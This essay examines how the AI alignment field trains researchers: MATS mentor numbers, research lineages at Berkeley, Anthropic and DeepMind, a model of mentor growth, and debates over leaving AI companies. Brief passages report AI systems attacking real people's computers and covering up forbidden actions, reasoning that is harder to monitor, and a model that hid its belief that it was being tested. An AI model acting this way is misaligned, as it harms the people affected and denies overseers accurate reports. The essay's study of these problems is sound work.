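For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS had more willing mentors than places for them, which does not quite fit the common view that the field lacks mentors. *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 people offered to be mentors and together asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to admit only 80. MATS turned some of the mentors away after asking experts how good their research directions were. Mentors whom the experts rate highly may still be rare, but because experts agree so poorly about proposals, some of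 the people MATS turned away may have been as good as those it took.

MATS itself puts more weight on applicants. It describes reducing AI risk as a problem short of talent, and its analysts suspect that the applicant pool limits how good a cohort can be. To expand, it has moved to three cohorts a year. The admission figures can be read as evidence for or against a shortage of good applicants. Mentors listed fewer than a quarter of the 804 applicants who reached them, perhaps because the rest were not good enough. But a mentor with room for one fellow has little reason to list ten, and MATS still had no immediate place for a third of the applicants they listed.

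Mentors' time may be the scarcest resource, since many mentors have full-time research jobs. MATS went from more than four fellows per mentor in 2022 to barely one in 2026, but it still guarantees an hour of mentoring a week. In universities, the pressure falls on professors. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand had drawn some academics into interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Professors who move for these reasons add to the number of supervisors in the field, but they may not have experience in it.

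### Stuart Russell's students at Berkeley

Most alignment mentors are too new to have former students who now train students of their own, but a few lineages already span three generations. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Its central idea was that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and should learn it from what they do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, developed this idea with Russell and two other Berkeley professors, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. They described a game in which a person and a robot share the same reward but only the person knows what it is. In later work they showed that such a robot can have a reason to let itself be switched off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot is doing something wrong.

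Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT and took on students of his own, including Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the list of open problems in interpretability. Adam Gleave, another of Russell's doctoral students, founded FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation.

The Berkeley centre fits Geison's definition of a research school well. It brought established scientists and doctoral students into regular contact in one institution, with a research programme they could describe in a sentence. The students then moved on to other topics. Gleave and Casper have mostly worked on finding weaknesses in AI systems, which is far from Russell's game. Moving away from a mentor's topic is associated with success in Ma and colleagues' data, but Berkeley's doctoral programme is also extremely selective, and its graduates would probably have done well in other groups.

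The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit also in Berkeley, comes close to meeting the definition, though it is not part of a university. Christiano founded it after leaving OpenAI, and Jacob Hilton, also from OpenAI, now runs it. It pursues one theoretical programme, to explain mathematically why neural networks behave as they do. MATS fellows who join it work in its offices, often see a mentor for two or three hours a week, and spend about a quarter of their time with other researchers. The programme has continued after its founder's departure, whereas many schools do not survive theirs. However, the centre does not have students who stay for years. METR, which tests what advanced AI models can do, began as a project inside the centre and is now a separate organisation.

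### Chris Olah and the interpretability researchers

In interpretability, Chris Olah comes close to what Ben-David and Collins called a founder, someone who trains others in a subject nobody taught him. At OpenAI, he and a small group, including Nick Cammarata, studied an image-recognition network one neuron at a time. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, where he started the interpretability team. Neel Nanda worked on that team early on and later led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

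Nanda has since mentored about 60 MATS fellows, a third as many people as Wundt supervised through a doctorate in his career. One was Bilal Chughtai, who wrote a paper with Nanda and Lawrence Chan about whether different networks learn the same mechanisms. In December 2025, Chughtai and Nanda, with Smith, Conmy and four colleagues, explained why their team at DeepMind had given up ambitious reverse-engineering. Conmy has his own MATS stream and interviews people from Nanda's five-week trial whom Nanda cannot take.

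Whether this is a school depends on which people one counts. The team at DeepMind has a leader, a shared programme and daily contact, but its members are employees, not students. The 60 fellows were students, but most spent a few months with Nanda and then went to different companies, non-profits and universities. Together they look more like Price's invisible college than a school, though with an unusually active teacher at the centre.

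Anthropic's team has gone further in bringing students into the group. In 2026 it published the J-lens, a method for reading out which concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. The method averages measurements from many positions in a text, some of which add mostly noise. Kola Ayonrinde, an Anthropic fellow, led a project to fix this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the new version sorts the model's internal states into clusters, measures each cluster separately and mostly discards those that give poor readings. In their tests it more reliably picked out the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. Ayonrinde was a newcomer improving the group's own instrument beside one of its senior members, much as Morrell described at Giessen, although the fellowship lasted only months.

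### How Anthropic's team changed its programme

On 3 December 2026 the team publicly revised its aims. It had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey now describes three main lines of work: catching misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise.

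Lindsey's reasons come largely from changes in the models. Developers have relied on a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing its reasoning down than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If written reasoning becomes less complete, researchers have to examine the model's internals. AI systems, including Claude, had also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators wanted to know what had been happening inside the models at the time.

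The programme's own results also contributed. Fully explaining a model's internal activity had proved difficult, but translating it into ordinary text was going better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt state is to the original, the more the description must have captured. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not require the descriptions to be true, so the team checked them by other means.

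Anthropic's team kept its members when it changed course, which counts in its favour as a school, whereas Laplace kept to his programme while younger physicists left it. But Anthropic had models to release and needed the new work, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from scientific judgement and how much from ordinary business needs. The DeepMind team had moved in much the same direction a year earlier. Because the two groups share an origin, their agreement is weaker evidence for the conclusion than it would be if they had started from different assumptions.

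Some of the disagreement comes from within the research school itself. Cammarata, who helped establish that single neurons were often too mixed to interpret, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire and thinks the mixing had ordinary causes. In the image network he and Olah studied, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. In networks of the same size, trained on the same data but with later design improvements, he finds that 99 to 100 per cent of them do.

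Ten days before Lindsey's update, a fellow at Anthropic published evidence that points the same way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output, as well as what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly stood for related ideas. They interpreted the neurons with the J-lens, so a trainee was using the group's newest technique to question one of its oldest assumptions. Their main example comes from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the pattern may be weaker in the largest models.

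## Proposals for growing alignment research

Russell's students and Olah's former colleagues now train others, but most people in the field still learn from mentors who entered it recently. Proposals for growing alignment research differ mainly in where the additional mentors would come from. A simple equation makes the proposals easier to compare.

### How fast mentors can multiply

Let M(t) be the number of mentors in year t. Each mentor takes *c* trainees a year. A share *p* of those trainees become mentors themselves after a delay of *τ* years, and a share *d* of mentors stop each year. Then

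M(t+1) = (1 − *d*) × M(t) + *c* × *p* × M(t − *τ*).

The first term counts the mentors who stay. The second counts the new ones, whose own teachers were mentoring *τ* years earlier. If the number of mentors multiplies by the same factor *g* every year, dividing both sides by M(t) gives

*g* = (1 − *d*) + *c* × *p* / *g*^*τ*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* = 2, *p* = 0.1, *d* = 0.05 and *τ* = 3. Then *g* is 1.10, so the number of mentors grows by about 10 per cent a year. The table starts with 100 mentors and that growth rate, and shows the effect of one change at a time.

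| Change | Long-run growth | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 133 | 161 | 260 |
| Double *p*, the share who become mentors | 19% | 133 | 202 | 475 |
| Cut *τ*, the delay, from 3 years to 1 | 13% | 174 | 219 | 398 |
| Recruit 20 experienced mentors at once | 10% | 150 | 184 | 297 |

Turning more trainees into mentors gives the fastest growth in the long run but adds nobody for the first three years. Shortening the time trainees take to become mentors gives more mentors than that until about the seventh year. Recruiting helps immediately but doesn't make the field grow any faster afterwards.

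There are figures for some of these inputs. MATS runs three cohorts a year, each with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so *c* is 1.2 if each mentor takes part once a year and 3.6 if each takes part in all three cohorts. The share of fellows who become mentors is much less certain. It is very unlikely to exceed the share of alumni who still work in the field, which MATS has put at between 75 and 80 per cent, and is probably far lower.

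The number of technical researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, an average growth of 26 per cent a year. For the number of mentors to grow as fast through training alone, with the same delay and losses as before, between 17 and 52 per cent of fellows would have to become mentors. The number of MATS mentors grew much faster, from seven to about 100 in four years. Either many of them learned the subject elsewhere, or people became mentors in much less than three years. The equation counts a mentor with one year's experience the same as one with twenty, so it can estimate how quickly the field could grow but not how good the mentoring would be.

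### Admitting more newcomers

The most direct proposal is to admit more people to training programmes. Its best historical support is Giessen, where Liebig's reliable technique let many ordinary students do sound work. Most alumni of today's programmes also seem to stay in the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and estimated that around 80 per cent still worked in AI safety. The analysis presents this figure as rough, and it doesn't show how many would have entered the field anyway.

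More than 10 per cent of the fellows went on to take another fellowship, which the analysis describes as inefficient. These fellows may have finished a programme without finding a job, or they may have needed longer with a mentor than one programme gives. In the second case, another fellowship is a makeshift way of extending an apprenticeship.

Mentors' attention is the main limit on this proposal. In the equation, doubling the number of trainees has the same effect as doubling the share who become mentors, but only if trainees remain as likely to become mentors as before. Xing and colleagues found that students from big groups were 30 to 40 per cent less likely to go on to train anyone. If doubling *c* cut *p* by 35 per cent, the number of mentors would grow by 13 per cent a year instead of 19. Liebig avoided this limit partly because his apparatus replaced some of the teaching, and alignment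 has no equivalent.

The number of jobs is the other limit. Three MATS cohorts of 120 would produce 360 alumni a year. If about 78 per cent stayed, the field of 1,100 would gain 280 people and have to grow by a quarter every year to employ the alumni of this one programme. It grew by about 40 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. If funding slowed, the youngest researchers would probably suffer most, as the youngest mathematicians did when Soviet mathematicians arrived in American departments with few vacancies.

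### Whether newcomers drift towards easy problems

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks adding people in this way mostly adds work on the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* (2024), he compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He imagined two newcomers at a training programme. One spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to other work. The other picks an easier problem, has results at the end, and carries on.

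This can change the field even if neither newcomer is lazy or mistaken. Suppose that half of 100 newcomers choose hard problems and half choose easy ones, and that 20 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second stay. Of the 50 who remain, 40 work on easy problems. If those 50 mentor the next 100 newcomers, who divide between hard and easy problems as their mentors do and stay at the same rates, 64 of the 68 who stay will be working on easy problems.

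Wentworth applied the same reasoning to AI companies, arguing that a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will favour whichever safety researchers have a theory that allows it, even if he is sincerely worried. *What just happened?* makes a related criticism of what it calls "pragmatic alignment", whose proponents argued from consequences about how to make powerful AI go well but almost never called out others who misused such arguments. It also faults the wider community for not criticising the companies until recently.

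Wentworth acknowledged that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on. His argument therefore shows why a problem's popularity is poor evidence of its importance, but he needs separate reasons to think that the popular problems are unimportant. Liebig's analyses were easy by Wentworth's standard once the apparatus existed, but they were still useful because chemists could check each result and build on it.

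The history of sparse autoencoders supports both sides. Many people adopted a method that made steady, measurable progress, as Wentworth would predict. But members of the same community then published a disappointing test of it and changed direction, which they would have had little reason to do in a field that only rewarded visible progress. Wentworth could reply that both leading interpretability teams moved towards work with nearer and more measurable benefits. The evidence so far does not settle whether they were correcting a mistake or moving further towards problems on which progress is easier.

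Looking at what newcomers work on is a first step in testing Wentworth's claim. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, sorted the projects of four training programmes by theme to see which research directions the field favours. This can show whether projects are concentrated in a few themes, but a full test would also require following people who started on hard problems and finding out why they stopped.

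### Whether researchers stack

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a different objection to growth in 2023, writing that alignment researchers "don't seem to stack". He meant that even a much larger team of skilled people would not solve the problem much sooner. In his experience, the few researchers with a promising direction each pursued their own, and others could do little to speed them up.

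A formula from computing shows what this would mean. If a share *s* of a project can only happen in sequence, *n* people finish it in

*s* + (1 − *s*) / *n*

of the time one person would need. With *s* = 0.5, four people take 62.5 per cent of the time, and no number of people can take less than 50 per cent. Increasing the team from 100 to 400 would save less than 1 per cent of the original time.

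Liebig's laboratory at Giessen shows that the work of many researchers can add up, though only after Liebig had chosen the programme and the method. In the 1979 UNESCO study, the larger groups that kept up with smaller ones also had a coherent programme. Soares was describing a stage before anyone has found such a programme, so Liebig's example only partly answers his argument.

Adding researchers may be worthwhile even if they cannot speed each other up, because each one makes another attempt. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of finding the right approach, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and 400 have a 98 per cent chance. But 400 people who learned the same assumptions from the same few mentors might amount to only a handful of independent attempts. Soares's observation is therefore a stronger reason to want many different approaches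 than to want fewer people. It still raises a serious worry about time, because parallel attempts do not make any one attempt faster.

### A few deep schools

Another proposal is to concentrate experienced people in a few places where students stay for years. The best evidence for it is Waldinger's finding that students did much worse after losing strong teachers. Longer training would also give people time to fail at a hard problem and try again, which a three-month fellowship discourages.

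The equation makes deep schools look less attractive than their supporters might expect. Suppose a deep school takes one trainee per mentor each year instead of two, trains them for six years instead of three, and turns 30 per cent of them into mentors instead of 10 per cent. Mentors would grow by 11 per cent a year, barely more than before. The case for deep schools therefore depends on whether their graduates do better work, which the equation leaves out. The dismissals suggest that they do, at least in a mature field where people could tell who the best teachers were.

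Alignment research lacks that advantage. Experts who judge proposals agree only when they feel strongly, so a funder who picked three schools would rely on judgements that other experts might reverse. Researchers concentrated in a few schools would also share the same mistakes. Leading life scientists seem to have kept outsiders away from their subfields while they lived, and Laplace's circle attracted the most able young physicists in Paris to a programme that others later abandoned.

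Several rival schools would keep some of the benefit at less risk. When German universities competed, a student who disliked one professor's programme could move to another, as the mathematicians in Waldinger's data often did. Price observed that informal networks had replaced the great professors, which suggests that such schools could also stay in contact without working in one place.

### Scientists from other fields

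Wentworth proposed recruiting people with much stronger technical training, roughly that of a physicist with a doctorate and some research experience, who might make progress where most newcomers give up. Recruiting experienced scientists is also the only change in the table that adds mentors in the first year without shortening anyone's training.

Some physicists have changed other fields. Max Delbrück and Seymour Benzer, for example, both trained in physics before turning to biology. But these examples were chosen because they succeeded, and many physicists who moved into other fields had little influence there. The émigré chemists are better evidence, because American patenting grew more in their fields than in others, though they had already spent years working on those subjects. A physicist who takes up alignment brings general judgement about problems but has never seen an alignment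 project succeed or fail. Collins found that people could not learn to build the TEA laser from someone who knew all the details but had never made one work.

Senior scientists also need a reason to move. Flexner could not persuade established professors to join the Rockefeller Institute, whereas German physiologists moved into philosophy when their own field offered few chairs. Theoretical computer scientists may now have some reason to move. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, reports that papers of major-conference quality done almost entirely by AI are becoming more frequent. Researchers skilled at proving theorems may look for problems where people still have more to contribute, and parts of alignment theory would let them keep using their training.

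But many of those who move may go to AI companies. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that these companies are drawing professors and students out of universities, and that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. A senior scientist who leaves a university for a company may do good alignment research there, but will no longer supervise doctoral students. The gain for alignment depends on whether the new employer lets the scientist teach.

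### Posts outside AI companies

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped create modern AI, asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies (*If You Prioritize Safety, Leave Frontier AI Companies*, Bengio, 2026). He addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work, and wrote that he had once played down the risks because he wanted to continue the research he loved. He thinks safety work at the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship.

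Bengio was recruiting researchers for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he said it now lacked "time, and people like you". He also conceded that company researchers have far more information and resources than outsiders.

Some people had already made this move. A month earlier, Benton (2026) explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was joining METR because competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety.

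The blogger Scott Alexander opposes general calls to quit AI companies. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticizes the view that people, companies and countries should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" whatever their rivals do. Alexander supports a global pause, but thinks the world also needs a plan in case the race continues. In that plan, safety-minded companies stay ahead and use their lead for alignment research at the last moment. They would need the best alignment teams they could get, so he objects to asking their alignment staff to leave.

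Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepted that a pause will probably not happen and that the backup plan matters, but thought reasonable versions of quitting and speaking out would probably help even the backup plan. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the backup plan amounts to trusting one group to build dangerous AI first because its members consider themselves the good side.

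Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argued that any job a worried researcher refuses will go to someone equally talented but indifferent to the danger. Halberstadt added that an insider can steer the work towards methods that might still hold for much more capable systems, and can later resign in protest, which has more effect than never joining. If replacements are that easy to find, though, a company loses little research capacity when a researcher leaves for an independent organisation, which gains an experienced person. Halberstadt's case therefore depends on the worried researcher choosing better projects than the replacement would, and on the company allowing it.

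These writers disagree mostly about how to reduce the danger from AI, and much less about how to train researchers. The evidence on research organisations is relevant to training. Industrial laboratories were good places for creative work in the cases Heinze and colleagues studied, but most of the groups there did not stay in industry. A company researcher can mentor fellows, but the company can end the programme if its strategy changes, and its reviewers can stop a trainee from publishing.

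A sudden exodus would also leave trainees behind. If a mentor leaves a company for a non-profit, the fellows who stay lose the person they learned from, which can harm them seriously, as it did the students Waldinger studied. Mentors could reduce the loss by taking their trainees with them, as Courant brought former colleagues to New York. Independent organisations would then need money for juniors as well as for well-known senior staff.

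Limited access to the newest models is the hardest objection to answer. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast in April 2026, reports critics' concern that the most capable systems advance so fast, and cost so much to match, that Bengio's approach may come too late to matter. Much alignment research does not require building a rival model, and trainees can learn a great deal on small open models. But research on the newest failures requires access to the newest models, so research posts outside the companies would be much more useful if companies had to provide that access.

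### Apprenticeship when AI agents do the work

Apprentices have usually exchanged useful work for training. Liebig's students learned chemistry by performing analyses that his programme needed, and MATS fellows often take on projects that mentors want done. Experiments by Chen and colleagues showed that AI agents can now do much of this work.

A mentor who can give a project to an agent has less reason to give it to a trainee. If mentors in the illustrative model took one trainee a year instead of two, the number of mentors would grow by 4 per cent a year instead of 10. Trainees could also get less practice. The laser builders Collins studied learned things at the bench that nobody had thought to write down, and a student who only reads an agent's report may never realise they exist.

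Agents might also speed up learning. A fellow who spends twelve weeks on one project sees one outcome, but a fellow whose agents run the experiments might test dozens of ideas in that time. Writing down a prediction before each result would then give the fellow much more practice at judging ideas. That could shorten the delay before someone is ready to mentor, and the table shows how much this would help. But this practice works only when a result can show that the trainee was wrong, and the problems on which the agents did well were of this kind. For the problems Wentworth considers important, trainees would still depend on a mentor's opinion.

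The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules for 2027 in response to papers that their authors may not understand. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why people study it. Such an author often could not explain the result or suggest what to do next.

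STOC now requires authors to submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the paper on camera. *Author Video Instructions* allows AI to help with the slides, but a person must give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC also limited each author to five submissions, published the papers and removed anonymity. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, and STOC's list for 2027 has 1,665.

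The committee calls these rules experiments. The video is an imperfect test because viewers can't ask questions during a recording, so an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI model wrote. STOC wanted speakers who can answer basic questions. A short live conversation would test that better, but holding 1,665 of them would take a lot of reviewers' time.

Alignment programmes have a similar problem on a smaller scale. MATS and Anthropic report how many of their fellows publish, but if agents can do most of the work behind a paper, publication shows less about what a fellow has learned. A programme with 120 fellows is small enough to question each of them for an hour. Mentors could ask why the problem matters, which result would have changed the fellow's mind and what the fellow would try next. Their judgements would probably be as unreliable as those of experts assessing proposals,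 so several examiners would have to score each fellow independently.

### If there are only a few years

All these proposals face the objection that schools take decades to build and alignment research may not have that long. Liebig needed nearly twenty years to build the world's leading school of chemistry, and American patenting in the émigré chemists' fields took about as long to peak. Benton thinks AI agents smarter than any person may exist within a couple of years. Buterin describes a wide split between people who expect superintelligent AI in under three years and people who expect a change more like the industrial revolution, and thinks nobody should be very confident in either view.

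If the short estimate is right, most of the training proposals won't produce mentors in time. Trainees can still contribute as researchers long before they teach anyone, as Liebig's did within one to three years. Part of the delay at Giessen also came from a lack of money, and a modern funder could provide that at once. But early contributions and faster funding won't help much if the hardest problems need judgement that takes ten years to acquire.

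Uncertainty about the time left affects which proposal looks best. Suppose the critical period will come in either three years or ten, and only the number of mentors at that point matters. According to the table, cutting the delay would give 174 mentors after three years and 398 after ten, while doubling the share who become mentors would give 133 and 475. Cutting the delay is better only if the chance that the critical period comes in three years is above about 65 per cent. The figures are illustrative, but the same calculation would work with better ones.

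Alexander's two plans need different preparations. In one, he imagines safety-minded companies using their lead to work on alignment. That lead might last two or six months, which is too short to train new researchers, so existing teams would have to do the work. The other plan is a global pause, which he hopes would last decades and which would give research schools time to form. Students who began a doctorate at the start of such a pause could be training their own students well before it ended.
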